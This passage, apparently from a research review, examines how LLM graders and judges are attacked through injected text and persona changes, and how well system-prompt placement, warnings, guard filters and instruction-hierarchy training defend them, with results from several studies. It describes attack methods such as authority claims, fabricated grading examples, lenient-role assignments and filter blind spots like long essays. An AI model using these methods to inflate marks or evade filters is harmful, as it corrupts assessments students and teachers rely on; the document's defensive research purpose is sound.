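The operator's software can also drop part of the system prompt without any attacker. Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, traced such a fault in Paul, a personal assistant running on Claude Opus 4.5, after it answered its user's greeting by referring to Paul as someone else. The software included the persona in the system prompt when it started a session but left it out whenever it resumed one. In a test session, the system prompt shrank from 44,654 characters on the first turn to 27,478 on the second, although the conversation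 history was intact.

Fraile Navarro then reproduced the fault deliberately in sessions of 1 to 15 automated check-ins followed by a human message. None of the 20 sessions failed when the software sent the persona on every turn, but 37 of 40 failed in at least one way when it sent the persona only on the first turn. For instance, the assistant spoke of Paul as another person. Restoring the persona at the human message prevented the failure in all ten sessions that tested this.

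The loss of the persona was not always visible in the replies. After a friendly human conversation instead of the automated check-ins, none of 20 sessions showed the confusion about Paul, even though the persona was missing from the system prompt. Some assistants that had failed resumed normal conversation when the user corrected them. But when Fraile Navarro asked 18 of these recovered assistants who was speaking, none identified as Paul under the original scoring rules, compared with 15 of 17 assistants whose persona had stayed in place.

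The experiment tested only one model and didn't involve grading, but an evaluator that resumes saved sessions could lose its rubric in the same way, and its marks might still look normal. The operator can check for this by logging the full request that the software sends to the model, since a stored copy of the prompt doesn't show whether the model received it.

### Moving the rubric to the system message

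Gros and Gleave, of the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, tested whether a judge follows its instructions more reliably when they are in the system message. They compared five layouts on seven models and three tasks: maths marking, MT-Bench scores and Arena-Hard comparisons.

The simplest layout put the instructions and the answer in one user message. A second moved the instructions to the system message, and a third added a warning there that the answer might contain hostile text. The other two presented the answer as the result of a tool call, one with a warning and one without.

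Gros and Gleave automated the attacks so that every layout would face about the same effort. In each search, an attacking model proposed a text, received the text's success rate on 20 questions and a few of the judge's replies, and then tried to improve the text, for seven rounds in all. Three attacking models each ran six searches for every combination of judge, task and layout, making 1,890 searches in total. Gros and Gleave then tested the best text from each search on 60 new questions. The table shows the average success rates on the maths task.

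| Judge | All in user message | Instructions in system message | System message with warning | Answer as tool result | Tool result with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 28% | 43% | 2% | 60% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 71% | 75% | 65% | 97% | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58% | 66% | 36% | 91% | 28% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43% | 57% | 52% | 91% | 85% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 48% | 26% | 34% | 53% | 15% |
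| Qwen3.5 Flash | 50% | 52% | 36% | 80% | 68% |
| Qwen3 8B | 89% | 91% | 81% | 100% | 99% |

Moving the instructions to the system message raised the average success rate on six of the seven models. Gemma 4 was the exception, with a fall of 22 points. But the results varied greatly from one search to another, and Gros and Gleave give no margin of error for this comparison. A rough one follows from the standard deviations (SD) of the two sets of 18 searches:

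Margin ≈ 1.96 × √((SD₁² + SD₂²) / 18)

For GPT-5.4, the standard deviations were 0.36 and 0.42, so the margin is about 26 points, larger than the 15-point difference. None of the seven differences exceeds its margin. If placement had no effect and the models were independent, at least six of the seven models would still move in the same direction about one time in eight.

The other tasks don't show the same pattern. On MT-Bench, putting the rubric in the system message lowered the average attack success rate on five of the six models with usable results, and on Arena-Hard no model's rate changed by more than 5 points. The study therefore doesn't establish that this placement makes a judge easier to attack, but it also doesn't support the idea that it reliably protects the judge.

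Averages also understate what an attacker could achieve by repeating the search, because the attacker needs only one text that works well. With GPT-5.4's maths instructions in the system message, the best quarter of searches produced texts that succeeded on about 90% or more of the new questions.

### Why placement made so little difference

The move changed the label on the instructions and put a message boundary after them, but the instructions still came before the answer. If order affects a model more than the label does, the move should have little effect. Ye and colleagues note that swapping text between the system and user labels often leaves behaviour unchanged.

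*Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) separated these factors for instruction conflicts in AI agents, using 14 open models and almost 1.9 million scored replies. When a policy at the start of the system message conflicted with later lines, every Qwen model followed the later lines in most cases. In most of these conflicts, gpt-oss followed the policy, at least when it acted. A grader's prompt is arranged similarly, with the rubric at the start and the submission at the end, so instructions in the submission may benefit from their late position on some models.

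Putting rules in the system prompt also has no consistent effect when nobody is attacking. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) gave five models the same block of rules for an essay, either in the system prompt or in the user turn. With 160 rules, putting them in the user turn raised compliance by 6.6 percentage points on Claude Haiku and lowered it by 8.7 on Gemini Flash. One of two Qwen models did better with the rules in the user turn, and the other did slightly worse. Sonnet 5 showed no clear difference. An operator with a long rubric would have to test both placements on its own model.

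### What a warning adds

The warning in Gros and Gleave's study told the judge not to follow instructions inside the answer and to treat the answer strictly as text to evaluate. The next table shows how much the warning changed the attack success rate, in percentage points, when the judge's instructions were in the system message. Bold entries have a 95% interval that excludes zero.

| Judge | Maths | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
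|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | **−40.8** | +0.8 | **−3.1** |
| GPT-5.4 mini | −10.2 | −8.1 | −1.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | **−30.2** | +8.6 | −2.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −5.6 | – | +0.3 |
| Gemma 4 26B | +7.8 | +15.9 | +1.9 |
| Qwen3.5 Flash | −16.2 | +8.0 | −3.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | −9.2 | +7.8 | +4.6 |

The table leaves out Haiku's MT-Bench result because the software often couldn't read the format of its scores. The warning nearly eliminated successful attacks on GPT-5.4 in the maths task and roughly halved them on Sonnet 4.6. It did not clearly help any model on MT-Bench, where five of the six differences were in the wrong direction, though none clearly. On Arena-Hard, the attacks' success rates were already low, so the warning had little to improve. Gros and Gleave tested only one basic wording of the warning, while Li and colleagues compared four sets of protective instructions for grading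 students' answers.

The warning's effect also depended on the answer's label. Gros and Gleave had expected a tool result to be the safest place for untrusted text because of its low rank. Their software presented the answer as the result of a tool call that the judge had never made. This clearly raised the success rate in 29 of 60 comparisons and clearly lowered it in only one.

On GPT-5.4, attacks succeeded 63% of the time when the answer was a tool result, even with warnings in both the system message and the tool's description. When the answer was in the user message, one warning kept the rate to 2%. On Sonnet 4.6, by contrast, the warnings cut the rate for tool results from 91% to 28%. Gros and Gleave suspect that training has taught models to rely on tools for facts, because search results and program outputs are usually correct. A false statement that software has already checked the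 answer may therefore seem more credible in a tool result.

More reasoning helped in one small test. Gros and Gleave replayed the maths attacks on GPT-5.4 mini with a medium reasoning setting. The success rate fell from 75% to 25% with the instructions in the system message, and from 65% to about 10% when the warning was added. These figures probably overstate the protection, because the attackers had developed their texts against the model without that setting and could not adapt them.

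The successful maths attacks mostly imitated an authority or claimed that someone had already verified the answer. They didn't usually give the judge a new persona. The attacking models were free to try this, so it was probably not the easiest method. But each attack text replaced the entire answer and had to work on every question without containing a solution. A judge playing a lenient teacher might accept a weak attempt but still reject a submission with no attempt. The study therefore can't show how well the system message or the warning would protect against a persona instruction added to a real attempt.

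### A strict reviewer in the system prompt

The peer-review experiment by Sahoo and colleagues comes closer to the frozen-persona proposal. The system prompt cast the model as a meticulous, impartial reviewer with strict rules. It had to presume rejection at the outset, reject any paper that scored 2 or less for technical soundness, and take half a point off its initial scores. The user turn contained the paper, including any hidden text. Sahoo and colleagues separated the two to test whether models would prioritize the system instructions.

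A fixed system prompt did not protect many open models. The strongest attack, which did not use a character, raised Mistral Small's acceptance rate by 86.26 percentage points. The abstract presents this figure as a decision flip rate, but the results table labels it as an increase in acceptances. The flip rate could be higher, because the increase is net of any acceptances that the attack turned into rejections. On the same model, the three techniques that gave the reviewer a new identity raised the acceptance rate by 14, 24 and 51 points.

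No technique changed GPT-5's acceptance rate, and its scores were also stable, so the result doesn't simply reflect a high bar for acceptance. The riddle-solver identity raised its average total by 0.34 points out of 35, and false claims of praise from earlier reviewers lowered it by 0.96.

Sahoo and colleagues also describe how two models reviewed a conference template that contained formatting advice and no research. With hidden text in the file, Mistral Small gave it 35 out of 35 and a strong acceptance. Gemini 2.5 Flash returned no scores. Its reply cited a conflict between the hidden request and its core instruction to act as a meticulous and impartial reviewer, and the lack of any research to assess. This fits the idea that a fixed persona can help a model resist hidden instructions, but it is a single reply, and a model's explanation may not describe what caused its behaviour. The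 study also counts a reply without scores as a failed attack, even though such a reply would leave a conference without a review.

The experiment shows that a strict persona in the system prompt is not enough to protect every evaluator. It can't show how much protection the persona gives, because every run used the same system prompt. No runs removed the persona or moved it to the user turn, so GPT-5's stability could be due to the prompt or to the model itself. The choice of model mattered a great deal, since all 13 models received the same instructions and their largest increases in acceptances ranged from zero to 86 points.

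### Changing a persona without editing it

Users can change the character a model plays even when they can't edit the prompt that assigned it. Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Jailbreaking in Large Language Models*, gave eight models a personality through the system prompt and then tried to reverse it using only user messages. They measured personality with questionnaires on the Big Five traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), each scored from 1 to 5. For k targeted traits, their success measure is:

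Success = 100 / (4k) × sum of max(0, shift in the intended direction)

The largest possible shift on a trait is 4 points, so 100% means every targeted trait moved from one end of its scale to the other. A shift in the wrong direction counts as zero. The table compares three kinds of user text on one questionnaire: unrelated filler, an open role-play that rejected the original persona, and text that only implied the opposite traits.

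| Model | Filler | Open role-play | Implied traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3% | 62% | 79% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 3% | 32% | 82% |
| o3-mini | 2% | 74% | 77% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1% | 92% | 96% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2% | 81% | 70% |
| MedGemma 27B | 2% | 71% | 71% |
| ChatHaruhi | 7% | 38% | 45% |

The filler had almost no effect, so the length of the added text doesn't explain the changes. The open role-play had no effect on GPT-4o, but the implied traits moved its scores by an average of about 3.6 of the 4 possible points. A filter or warning aimed at open requests for a new persona could therefore miss the text that changes scores most on some models. One user message was enough to change the scores in these tests, so starting a new conversation for each submission wouldn't necessarily prevent the problem.

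The figures probably overstate how much the models' behaviour changed in general, because the added text resembled the questionnaires that measured the result, and a model may partly have continued a pattern of answers. Effects were smaller when the models acted as tutors, counsellors and customer-service agents, where success reached at most about 30%, on Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3. Human raters largely agreed with GPT-5, which served as a judge, on these results (correlation 0.87).

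Sandhan and colleagues also tried three defences. Adding examples of the original persona slowed the change but didn't prevent it. A warning worked until the attack text grew long enough. Paraphrasing the user's text before the model read it gave inconsistent results because the new wording sometimes kept the attack's meaning.

None of these experiments measured grading. The attacks in the applied tests also made helpful characters less agreeable, whereas a student would want a grader to become more generous. A change in personality may also have little effect on marks, as Wu and Henriksson found when they steered two Qwen3 models. Sandhan and colleagues' experiment does show that a model's character can change even when its system prompt is fixed. The eight models tested are now old, so the percentages may not hold for current ones.

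### Personas in long conversations

A persona can also fade when nobody is trying to change it, as Sampedro Mazon and colleagues found over 30 turns. Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues assigned eight fictional characters to seven models in *Persistent Personas?* (2025) and held conversations of more than 100 rounds. Some were interviews about the character's life, and others were ordinary requests for help with tasks such as planning travel or finding recipes. At ten points in each conversation, they inserted test questions to see how the model responded after that much history.

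The models' in-character knowledge, style and consistency all declined over the conversations, and declined faster when users asked for help with tasks. On the personality questionnaire, the models' results moved away from the assigned characters and towards their results without a persona. Even the longest conversations were well within the models' context limits, so the software had not cut off the persona.

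In the longer experiment, the system message stayed in place throughout, unlike in the fault that Fraile Navarro investigated. Sending the persona on every turn prevented all the failures in that earlier case, but those sessions had at most 15 automated check-ins and were tested for gross errors of identity, while the longer experiment used finer measures of character. Sending the prompt every time is therefore necessary, but the persona can still weaken over time.

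As its persona fades, a grader will probably return to the model's usual way of marking, which could be more lenient or harsher than the persona's. Luz de Araujo and colleagues did not test whether a rubric in the system prompt also loses influence. They found that models with a persona initially followed general instructions less well than models without one, and that in the interviews this difference shrank as the persona faded. An operator who wants accurate marks may therefore do better with a plain rubric than with an elaborate persona.

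Coding assistants show a similar drift from their normal manner. *ContextEcho* (2026) studied 23 models from 10 organisations in long programming sessions and found substantial drift in some of them. Compressing the earlier conversation to save space didn't reliably reset the drift, and the average change across 169 compressions was only −0.03. Adding an anchor strengthened the usual assistant manner in every model.

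### The missing comparison

No published test of a judge appears to vary both the persona and its placement in the system or user message. In the SLMJury study, Laddha and colleagues put all six personas in the system message and used a baseline with no system message. Gros and Gleave varied the placement of the instructions but not the persona. Their MT-Bench and Arena-Hard instructions include a minimal role, that of an impartial judge, so moving the instructions also moved the role. But no run removed that role, and the attacks did not typically give the model a competing one.

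A suitable test would add the same lenient persona to good and bad work, once with the rubric in the user message and once with it in the system message. The relevant outcome is how much the persona narrows the gap between the marks for good and bad work:

Protection = (gap lost with the rubric in the user message) − (gap lost with the rubric in the system message)

Suppose the evaluator normally scores good work 40 marks above bad work. If the persona reduces that gap to 10 marks when the rubric is in the user message, but only to 25 when it is in the system message, then using the system message preserves an extra 15 marks of the gap. Repeating the test with a fixed evaluator persona added to the rubric would show whether that persona gives any protection beyond the rubric itself. The rubric would have to come before the submission in every version, so that an effect of order isn't mistaken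 for an effect of the system label.

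## Do preventive instructions and injection filters protect automatic graders?

Preventive instructions tell the grader to distrust the student's text. An operator can also use a guard model as a filter to screen each answer before grading. In the main comparison of the two, a good filter blocked most hand-written attacks, including one that assigned the grader a lenient role, but some graders remained almost unprotected when given preventive instructions.

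Researchers have studied attacks on LLM judges more than ways to protect them. Al Masoud and colleagues reviewed 45 publications on LLM judges and security, and their classification has a category for attacking judges but none for defending them.

### Three kinds of attack on five graders

The main comparison, by Li, Filippov and colleagues at Michigan State University, used 30 questions with 100 real student answers to each. Most came from college classes on artificial intelligence. The others were an essay task for pupils in grades 7 to 10, four chemistry questions and four earth science questions. Five models graded each answer five times, and the study averaged the results. The attack text appeared only in the student's answer, as in the smaller of the role-play tests in *GradingAttack*.

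The study compared three families of attack:

- **Hand-written texts.** There were five short templates. Three claimed that the rubric, the reference answer or the question had changed, one openly demanded full credit, and one gave the grader the role of a lenient instructor.
- **Automated search.** An attacking model wrote a text, saw the scores it earned and tried to improve it. The scores didn't show why a text had failed, so this family was weaker and less consistent than the hand-written one.
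- **Fabricated grading examples.** The answer included 32 invented examples in which a grader gave full marks to undeserving answers. These contained no persona and no open order.

The attacks succeeded in 56.9% of cases, averaged over all graders, question sets and attack families, with any rise in the score counted as a success. The Michigan State team rated the fabricated examples as the strongest family. The examples' advantage was clearest on Claude Sonnet 4.6, where they succeeded in 20% to 72% of cases, depending on the question set, while the other two families stayed below 10%. But the hand-written texts did better on Gemini 3 Flash and Llama-3.1-8B.

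The published results pool the five hand-written templates, and the appendix doesn't give separate figures for the lenient instructor, but the pooled rates limit what its success rate could be. If the templates counted equally and their average success rate was P, the lenient instructor's rate must lie between 5P − 4 and 5P, and also between 0 and 1. On Llama-3.1-8B, the pooled rate without a defence was 100%, so the lenient instructor must have succeeded every time. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, the pooled rate was about 5%, so the lenient instructor can have succeeded at most about 27% of the time.

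### Instructions against a filter

The Michigan State team wrote three preventive instructions. A trust boundary before the student's answer told the grader to treat everything between two markers as untrusted. A check after the answer listed common tricks, including attempts to reassign the grader's role, and told the grader to ignore them. A final constraint after the rubric restated that only the official rubric was valid. A fourth version combined all three.

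The filter was PIGuard, a small text classifier that labels a passage as harmless or as an injection. The table shows the success rate of the hand-written attacks, with score inflation in brackets as a percentage of the scale. The figures without a defence are unweighted averages across the four question sets.

| Grader | No defence | Preventive instructions | PIGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 77.5% (+23.1) | 54.0% (+10.5) | 6.3% (+2.6) |
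| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.7% (+43.5) | 56.3% (+32.0) | 22.2% (+5.1) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.4% (−1.5) | 3.3% (−3.0) | 0.8% (+0.1) |
| Qwen3-4B | 60.4% (+21.5) | 23.2% (+3.8) | 4.1% (+0.7) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% (+60.6) | 94.9% (+55.0) | 7.0% (+2.3) |

Preventive instructions helped Qwen3-4B most and Llama-3.1-8B hardly at all. The distrust warning in Gros and Gleave's study had similarly uneven effects, so operators have to test the wording on their own graders. On Llama-3.1-8B, the pooled success rate of 94.9% means the lenient-instructor attack still succeeded at least 74% of the time, again assuming equal weights. With no defence, Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted the hand-written attacks better than three of the other graders did with PIGuard.

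With preventive instructions, the attacks still raised more than half of the scores on both GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, but the average rise was three times as large on Gemini. The success rate alone does not show that the remaining problem is more serious on Gemini.

Preventive instructions had very little effect on honest answers. The team graded these answers with and without the instructions and measured the average difference:

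Average score difference = (sum of |score with instructions − score without|) / number of answers

The formula ignores the direction of each change, so rises and falls can't cancel out. Even so, the largest difference was below 1%. Preventive instructions are worth adding even where they protect only modestly, because they need no second model and barely affect honest students.

### What happens to a flagged answer

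The comparison favours the filter in one respect. When PIGuard flagged an attacked answer, the Michigan State team gave it the score it had received before the attack. A real grading system doesn't have that score, so it would have to remove the injected text and grade the rest, or send the answer to a teacher. Removal might leave some of the attack in place or delete part of the student's work. The filter's figures therefore measure how well it detects attacks, assuming that something else then produces the right mark.

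Under the same assumption, an attack can succeed only if the filter misses it, so the 22.2% success rate for Gemini 3 Flash is puzzling. The appendix shows that PIGuard missed none of the hand-written attacks on that grader in three of the question sets and about 23% in the essay set. If the four sets count equally, it missed about 6% overall, and the success rate should be no higher than that. The success rates for GPT-5-mini and Llama-3.1-8B were close to the share of missed attacks. The rates for Qwen3-4B and especially Claude Sonnet 4.6 were lower than that share, which is possible because a missed attack can still fail to raise the score. The Gemini figure may come from a different way of averaging, or it may be an error.

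### Missed essays and false alarms

For the hand-written family of attacks, the PIGuard filter flagged 93.9% of attacked answers (its recall), and 99.6% of the answers it flagged contained an attack (its precision).

PIGuard caught about 75% of the hand-written attacks in the essay set and all of them in the other three question sets, so it must have caught the lenient instructor every time in those three. On GPT-5-mini, its recall for essays was between 74% and 75% for all three attack families, which suggests that the essays caused the misses, not the style of attack.

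The length of the essays is a likely explanation. *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024), which describes PIGuard under its earlier name, set a maximum input of 512 tokens. The essays were between 150 and 550 words long, so the filter may not have processed the ends of the longest ones. *PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern outside grading. PIGuard reduced the success rate of plain injected instructions from 86% to 15% in short reading passages, but only from 85% to 80% in long government reports. Operators who grade essays should therefore ensure that the filter checks the whole submission, in overlapping parts if necessary.

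False alarms were rare, but even a low rate can matter when few students cheat. The recall and precision above come from equal numbers of attacked and honest answers, and they imply that PIGuard flagged about 0.4% of the honest ones. If 100 of 10,000 answers contained an attack, PIGuard would flag about 94 of them, along with about 37 of the 9,900 honest answers. More than a quarter of the flagged students would have done nothing wrong, despite the published precision of 99.6%. Sending a flagged answer to a teacher would be safer than giving it an automatic zero.

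### Why PIGuard recognises role-play

PIGuard does well on the hand-written family because those texts resemble its training examples, which is also how the Michigan State team explains the filter's high recall. Li and Liu trained it on 61,089 harmless texts and 15,666 attacks. At least 710 of the attacks came from public collections of jailbreak prompts, where role-play is common. Thousands more came from a prompt-hacking competition and from collections of injected instructions.

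However, a filter can be familiar with this kind of text and still miss these attacks. Llama Guard looks for harmful content, and in most of the team's tests it flagged none of the answers containing attacks. A request for a high mark contains nothing harmful, so a filter can detect it only by recognizing it as an attempt to control the grader.

A filter trained on attacks can also learn to react to single words. Li and Liu wrote 339 harmless sentences containing words common in attacks, such as "ignore". Meta's PromptGuard classified fewer than 1% of them correctly. To reduce this problem in their own filter, Li and Liu first trained it normally and then gave it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so any token the filter flagged revealed a false association. They had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless sentences with those tokens, added them to the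 training data and retrained the filter from scratch.

This raised accuracy on the 339 sentences from 64.3% to 87.3% and slightly improved the detection of real attacks, from 76.0% to 77.4%. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) later published the method and the renamed filter in *PIGuard*. The filter still flagged almost 19% of harmless sentences that contained three of the suspicious words, so answers in a computer security course might trigger many more false alarms than the school science answers did.

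It is also unclear how PIGuard would treat a persona without an order. Its harmless training examples include 170 prompts from *Awesome ChatGPT Prompts*, a public collection known for prompts that ask the model to play a role. Training on these examples may make the filter rely on other signs of an attack. In the Michigan State study, the lenient role came with a policy of full credit, and the filter may have responded to that policy.

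### Less familiar attacks

The filters performed worse as the attacks became less like those in public collections. OSS-Guard, a much larger filter with 20 billion parameters, matched PIGuard on the hand-written family but failed almost completely on the other families.

| Attack family | PIGuard: attacks caught | OSS-Guard: attacks caught |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written texts | 93.9% | 95.8% |
| Automated search | 88.0% | 6.5% |
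| Fabricated grading examples | 78.1% | 3.3% |

PIGuard's recall for fabricated examples varied widely between question sets. On GPT-5-mini, it was 96% for chemistry and 51% for earth science. With PIGuard, the fabricated examples still succeeded in 15% to 23% of cases, depending on the grader. With preventive instructions, they succeeded in 40% to 84%. These attacks are long and conspicuous, so a length limit on short answers, which ordinary software can enforce, would probably stop many of them before a model read the text.

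*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* offers a reason why filters detect attacks that give instructions more easily than attacks that work through their content. Filters look for the wording of a command, which the second kind of attack may not contain. The paper proposes to detect such attacks by checking whether several models reach the same verdict. The models would need different weaknesses, because their agreement would be weak evidence if the same text misled all of them.

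Outside grading, Geng and colleagues tested PIGuard on 13 data sets, including question answering, summarisation and code. Two kinds of fixed attack succeeded in 22% and 27% of cases on average. In a third kind, a model rewrote the attack after learning whether the filter had blocked it, and the success rate rose to 79%. The student in the Michigan State study never receives that information, so the 79% applies to a more capable attacker. Still, the result shows that high recall on a fixed collection doesn't guarantee protection.

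PIGuard gave no protection in another of their tests, where the attacker put false information in a document without an explicit instruction. The attack succeeded 81% of the time with or without the filter. Text that makes a grader more lenient by implying a character might be similarly hard to filter. In Sandhan and colleagues' study, implied traits changed models' personalities without an explicit request, but nobody has published a test of such text against a grader with a filter.

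A filter can also keep attack success rates low by blocking almost everything. Attention Tracker, which looks for suspicious patterns in a model's internal attention, held the success rate of nearly all attacks to about 1% or less. But it also rejected most harmless documents, so the system's average score on its ordinary tasks fell from 0.74 to 0.15. In grading, a filter like this would send nearly every answer back to a teacher.

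### Where the grader's attention went

The Michigan State team also examined how preventive instructions affect attention, the mechanism a language model uses to weight other parts of the text as it processes each token. They averaged the attention weights over all layers of Qwen3-4B and compared the averages across sentences.

Without an attack, each sentence of the rubric received an attention weight between 0.005 and 0.015. Injected text lowered attention to the rubric by about 0.001, five times the drop elsewhere, and received more attention than the rubric did. With preventive instructions, the rubric received more attention than the injected text.

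| Instruction | Position | Attention to the instruction | Attention to the injected text | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust boundary | before the answer | 0.073 | 0.0095 | 54.5% |
| Check for tricks | after the answer | 0.071 | 0.0151 | about 28% |
| Final constraint | after the rubric | about 0.090 | 0.0143 | about 32% |

Attention weights add up to a fixed total, so any added sentence takes some attention away from the rest. If the figures are shares of that total, this effect alone would explain a reduction of only 7% to 9%. It also can't explain why the boundary reduced attention to the attack much more than the final constraint did, since the final constraint received the most attention.

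The team attributes the difference to position and framing. In a model such as Qwen3-4B, each token can draw only on the text before it. A boundary placed before the injected text can therefore affect how the model represents that text, while a warning placed after it can affect only the tokens that follow the warning.

This explanation is plausible, but the three instructions also differed in wording and length. To isolate the effect of position, the experimenter would have to put the same instruction before the answer in one run and after it in another. The analysis also covers only one small model, and averaging over all layers can hide the few parts that most affect the mark.

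Attention shows which text a model draws on, not how that text affects its output. A grader might attend strongly to an injected order without following it, or follow one that gets little attention. To show that the boundary protects the marks, an experimenter has to measure the marks. The experimenter could also reduce attention to the injected text directly, without adding any instruction, and check whether the marks return to normal.

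### The cost of older defences

*LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test framework called RobustJudge and uses it to compare eight defences. Most of the judges it tests are small models that newer ones have overtaken, although a revised version adds GPT-5 and gpt-oss-120B. The attacks it discusses by name don't rely on personas, but the paper is still useful because it measures how much a defence disadvantages honest users.

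The defences protected judges that scored translations. Delimiters mark where the answer begins and ends, and a "sandwich" repeats the instructions after the answer. StruQ separates trusted instructions from untrusted text with a fixed structure. Perplexity filters reject text to which a language model assigns low probability. Re-tokenization breaks words into unusual pieces to disrupt an attack. The LLM detector is a second model used to detect manipulation.

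Li, Xu and colleagues combined security and cost in one score:

Combined risk = (attack success rate + share of honest behaviour lost) / 2

For the detectors, honest behaviour means accepting harmless inputs. For the other defences, it means how little the defence changes the judge's scores when there is no attack. The paper gives no combined risk for an undefended judge, so the first row is based on the 59.7% attack success rate implied by its other figures and assumes no loss of honest behaviour, since there is no defence to cause one.

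| Defence | Attacks still successful | Honest behaviour kept | Combined risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.7% | 100% | 29.9% |
| LLM detector | 27.3% | 66.7% | 30.3% |
| Delimiters | 61.1% | 93.4% | 33.9% |
| Warning instructions | 61.8% | 93.0% | 34.4% |
| Sandwich | 63.8% | 92.2% | 35.8% |
| Adapted StruQ | 59.8% | 84.1% | 37.9% |
| Perplexity by section | 21.7% | 40.0% | 40.8% |
| Perplexity | 27.7% | 43.3% | 42.2% |
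| Re-tokenization | 16.8% | 29.7% | 43.6% |

By this score, no defence did better than using none. The LLM detector did almost as well, and the difference is far smaller than the variation between languages. Delimiters, warnings and the sandwich defence didn't reduce the attacks' success at all. The Michigan State team got better results from a boundary and warnings on most of its graders, which suggests that some newer models follow such instructions more reliably. Llama-3.1-8B, which appears in both studies, is an exception.

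The success rates in RobustJudge should be read with some caution, because the framework compares the change in the judge's score with the change in an automatic measure of the answer's quality. If the attack text lowers that measure and the judge's score stays the same, the attack counts as a success. This is reasonable if the added text really makes the translation worse, but the judge may have ignored the added text. GPT-5's average success rate of 82.8% across seven attacks may partly reflect such cases, since its scores usually changed little.

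RobustJudge also found that the main judging prompt can matter as much as a special defence. With one attack, Mistral-7B failed to prefer the reference answer in 37.5% of comparisons under a simple prompt and 96.3% under the more detailed Arena-Hard prompt. Li, Xu and colleagues then replaced parts of the Arena-Hard prompt one at a time and kept the changes that made the judge more robust, which lowered Mistral-7B's failure rate to 14.2%. But on OpenChat-3.5, the model they had used to develop the new prompt, the average failure rate over three attacks rose from 2.1% under the original Arena-Hard prompt to 6.1%.

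The equal weights in the combined risk suit a system where attacks are as common as honest submissions. In a class where one student in a hundred cheats, a detector that rejects a third of honest work would do far more harm than it prevents. PIGuard's false-alarm rate of about 0.4% makes screening student answers much more practical, although the two studies used different texts and attacks.

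## Can training or internal controls hold a model to its role?

Filters and warnings leave the grader unchanged, but developers can train a model to rank instructions more reliably, and anyone who runs an open model can adjust its internal activity while it works. Training has raised several open models' scores on conflicting instructions by about 20 percentage points, and one internal control cut harmful answers under persona attacks by nearly 60%. But the original tests of these methods didn't include an evaluator facing a persona attack, and the internal control may not stop a grader from playing a lenient teacher.

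### Conflicts that a program can check

Zheng, Balachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models*, trained models to reason about which instruction ranks higher. In the original exercises, the system prompt sets a rule that a short program can check, such as a minimum number of highlighted sections, and the user asks for something ordinary, such as a plan for a cheap, healthy meal. Claude Sonnet 4 rewrote half of the user messages to contradict the rule, for instance by asking for no special formatting. The underlying request stayed the same, so the original program could still check the answer. The resulting dataset, VerIH, contains 7,192 exercises.

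During reinforcement learning, the system prompt included a hint to think about how the two messages relate and to put the system prompt first if they conflicted. The model wrote out its reasoning before its answer, and the program rewarded answers that kept the rule.

The table compares five models before and after this training. The conflict scores come from IHEval, a benchmark of conflicting instructions. The models gave the harmful answers in response to jailbreak attempts from a public collection, while the system prompt contained safety rules. The untrained models also received the hint, so the differences come from the training.

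| Model | Conflict score | Harmful answers | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 34.3 → 57.2 | 73.3% → 54.7% | 77.1 → 77.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.5 → 63.5 | 64.1% → 41.3% | 80.9 → 80.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 47.8 → 66.0 | 49.6% → 31.8% | 83.5 → 83.9 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 91.0 → 92.5 | 38.2% → 24.0% | 90.0 → 89.6 |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 20.0 → 38.3 | 88.1% → 71.1% | 49.3 → 54.1 |

Harmful answers became less common even though the training exercises contained no safety material. For Qwen3-14B, the paper's text gives a drop of 27.6 percentage points, but that compares the trained model with an untrained one that lacked the hint. When both models have the hint, the drop is 17.8 points.

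On the newest model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the hint raised the conflict score from 71.1 to 91.0, and training added only 1.5 points. An operator with a recent model may therefore get much of the benefit from a few sentences in the system prompt, at least in ordinary conflicts.

Zheng and colleagues also removed or replaced parts of the method. On Qwen3-8B, the full method gave a conflict score of 63.5, and training only on exercises without a conflict gave 54.0. Training without written reasoning gave 45.3, slightly below the untrained model, and reduced the share of harmless requests the model answered to 77.6%. Random rewards gave 41.1. Training the model to copy a stronger model's reasoning and answers worked about as well on conflicts (65.3) but cut its general knowledge score from about 81 to 68.

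The full method only slightly reduced the share of harmless requests that the models answered, by 0.4 to 2.4 percentage points. Phi-4-mini-reasoning was a partial exception to the safety gains. Its failure rate on one set of prompt injections rose from 39.5% to 57.9%, but it also accepted far more legitimate inputs in that test (71.7%, up from 33.3%), so it may have been refusing less overall.

A model grader would need different training examples from VerIH's, in which the user's message openly contradicts a rule about format, length or keywords. A lenient persona may not contradict anything in the rubric, and no short program can decide whether an essay deserves 14 marks or 17. Developers could instead take work that human graders have already marked, add persona text to it, and reward the model for staying close to the human mark.

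### Labels from a logic solver

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Alignment*, used a logic solver to decide which instructions a model should follow. Their software splits everything the model receives into single instructions and gives each one an authority level A: 0 for the system prompt, 1 for the user, and 2 for tools and documents. A language model then looks for pairs that contradict each other. The solver chooses which instructions to keep (z = 1) and which to drop (z = 0):

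Maximise the sum of w × z, where w = B^(K − A)

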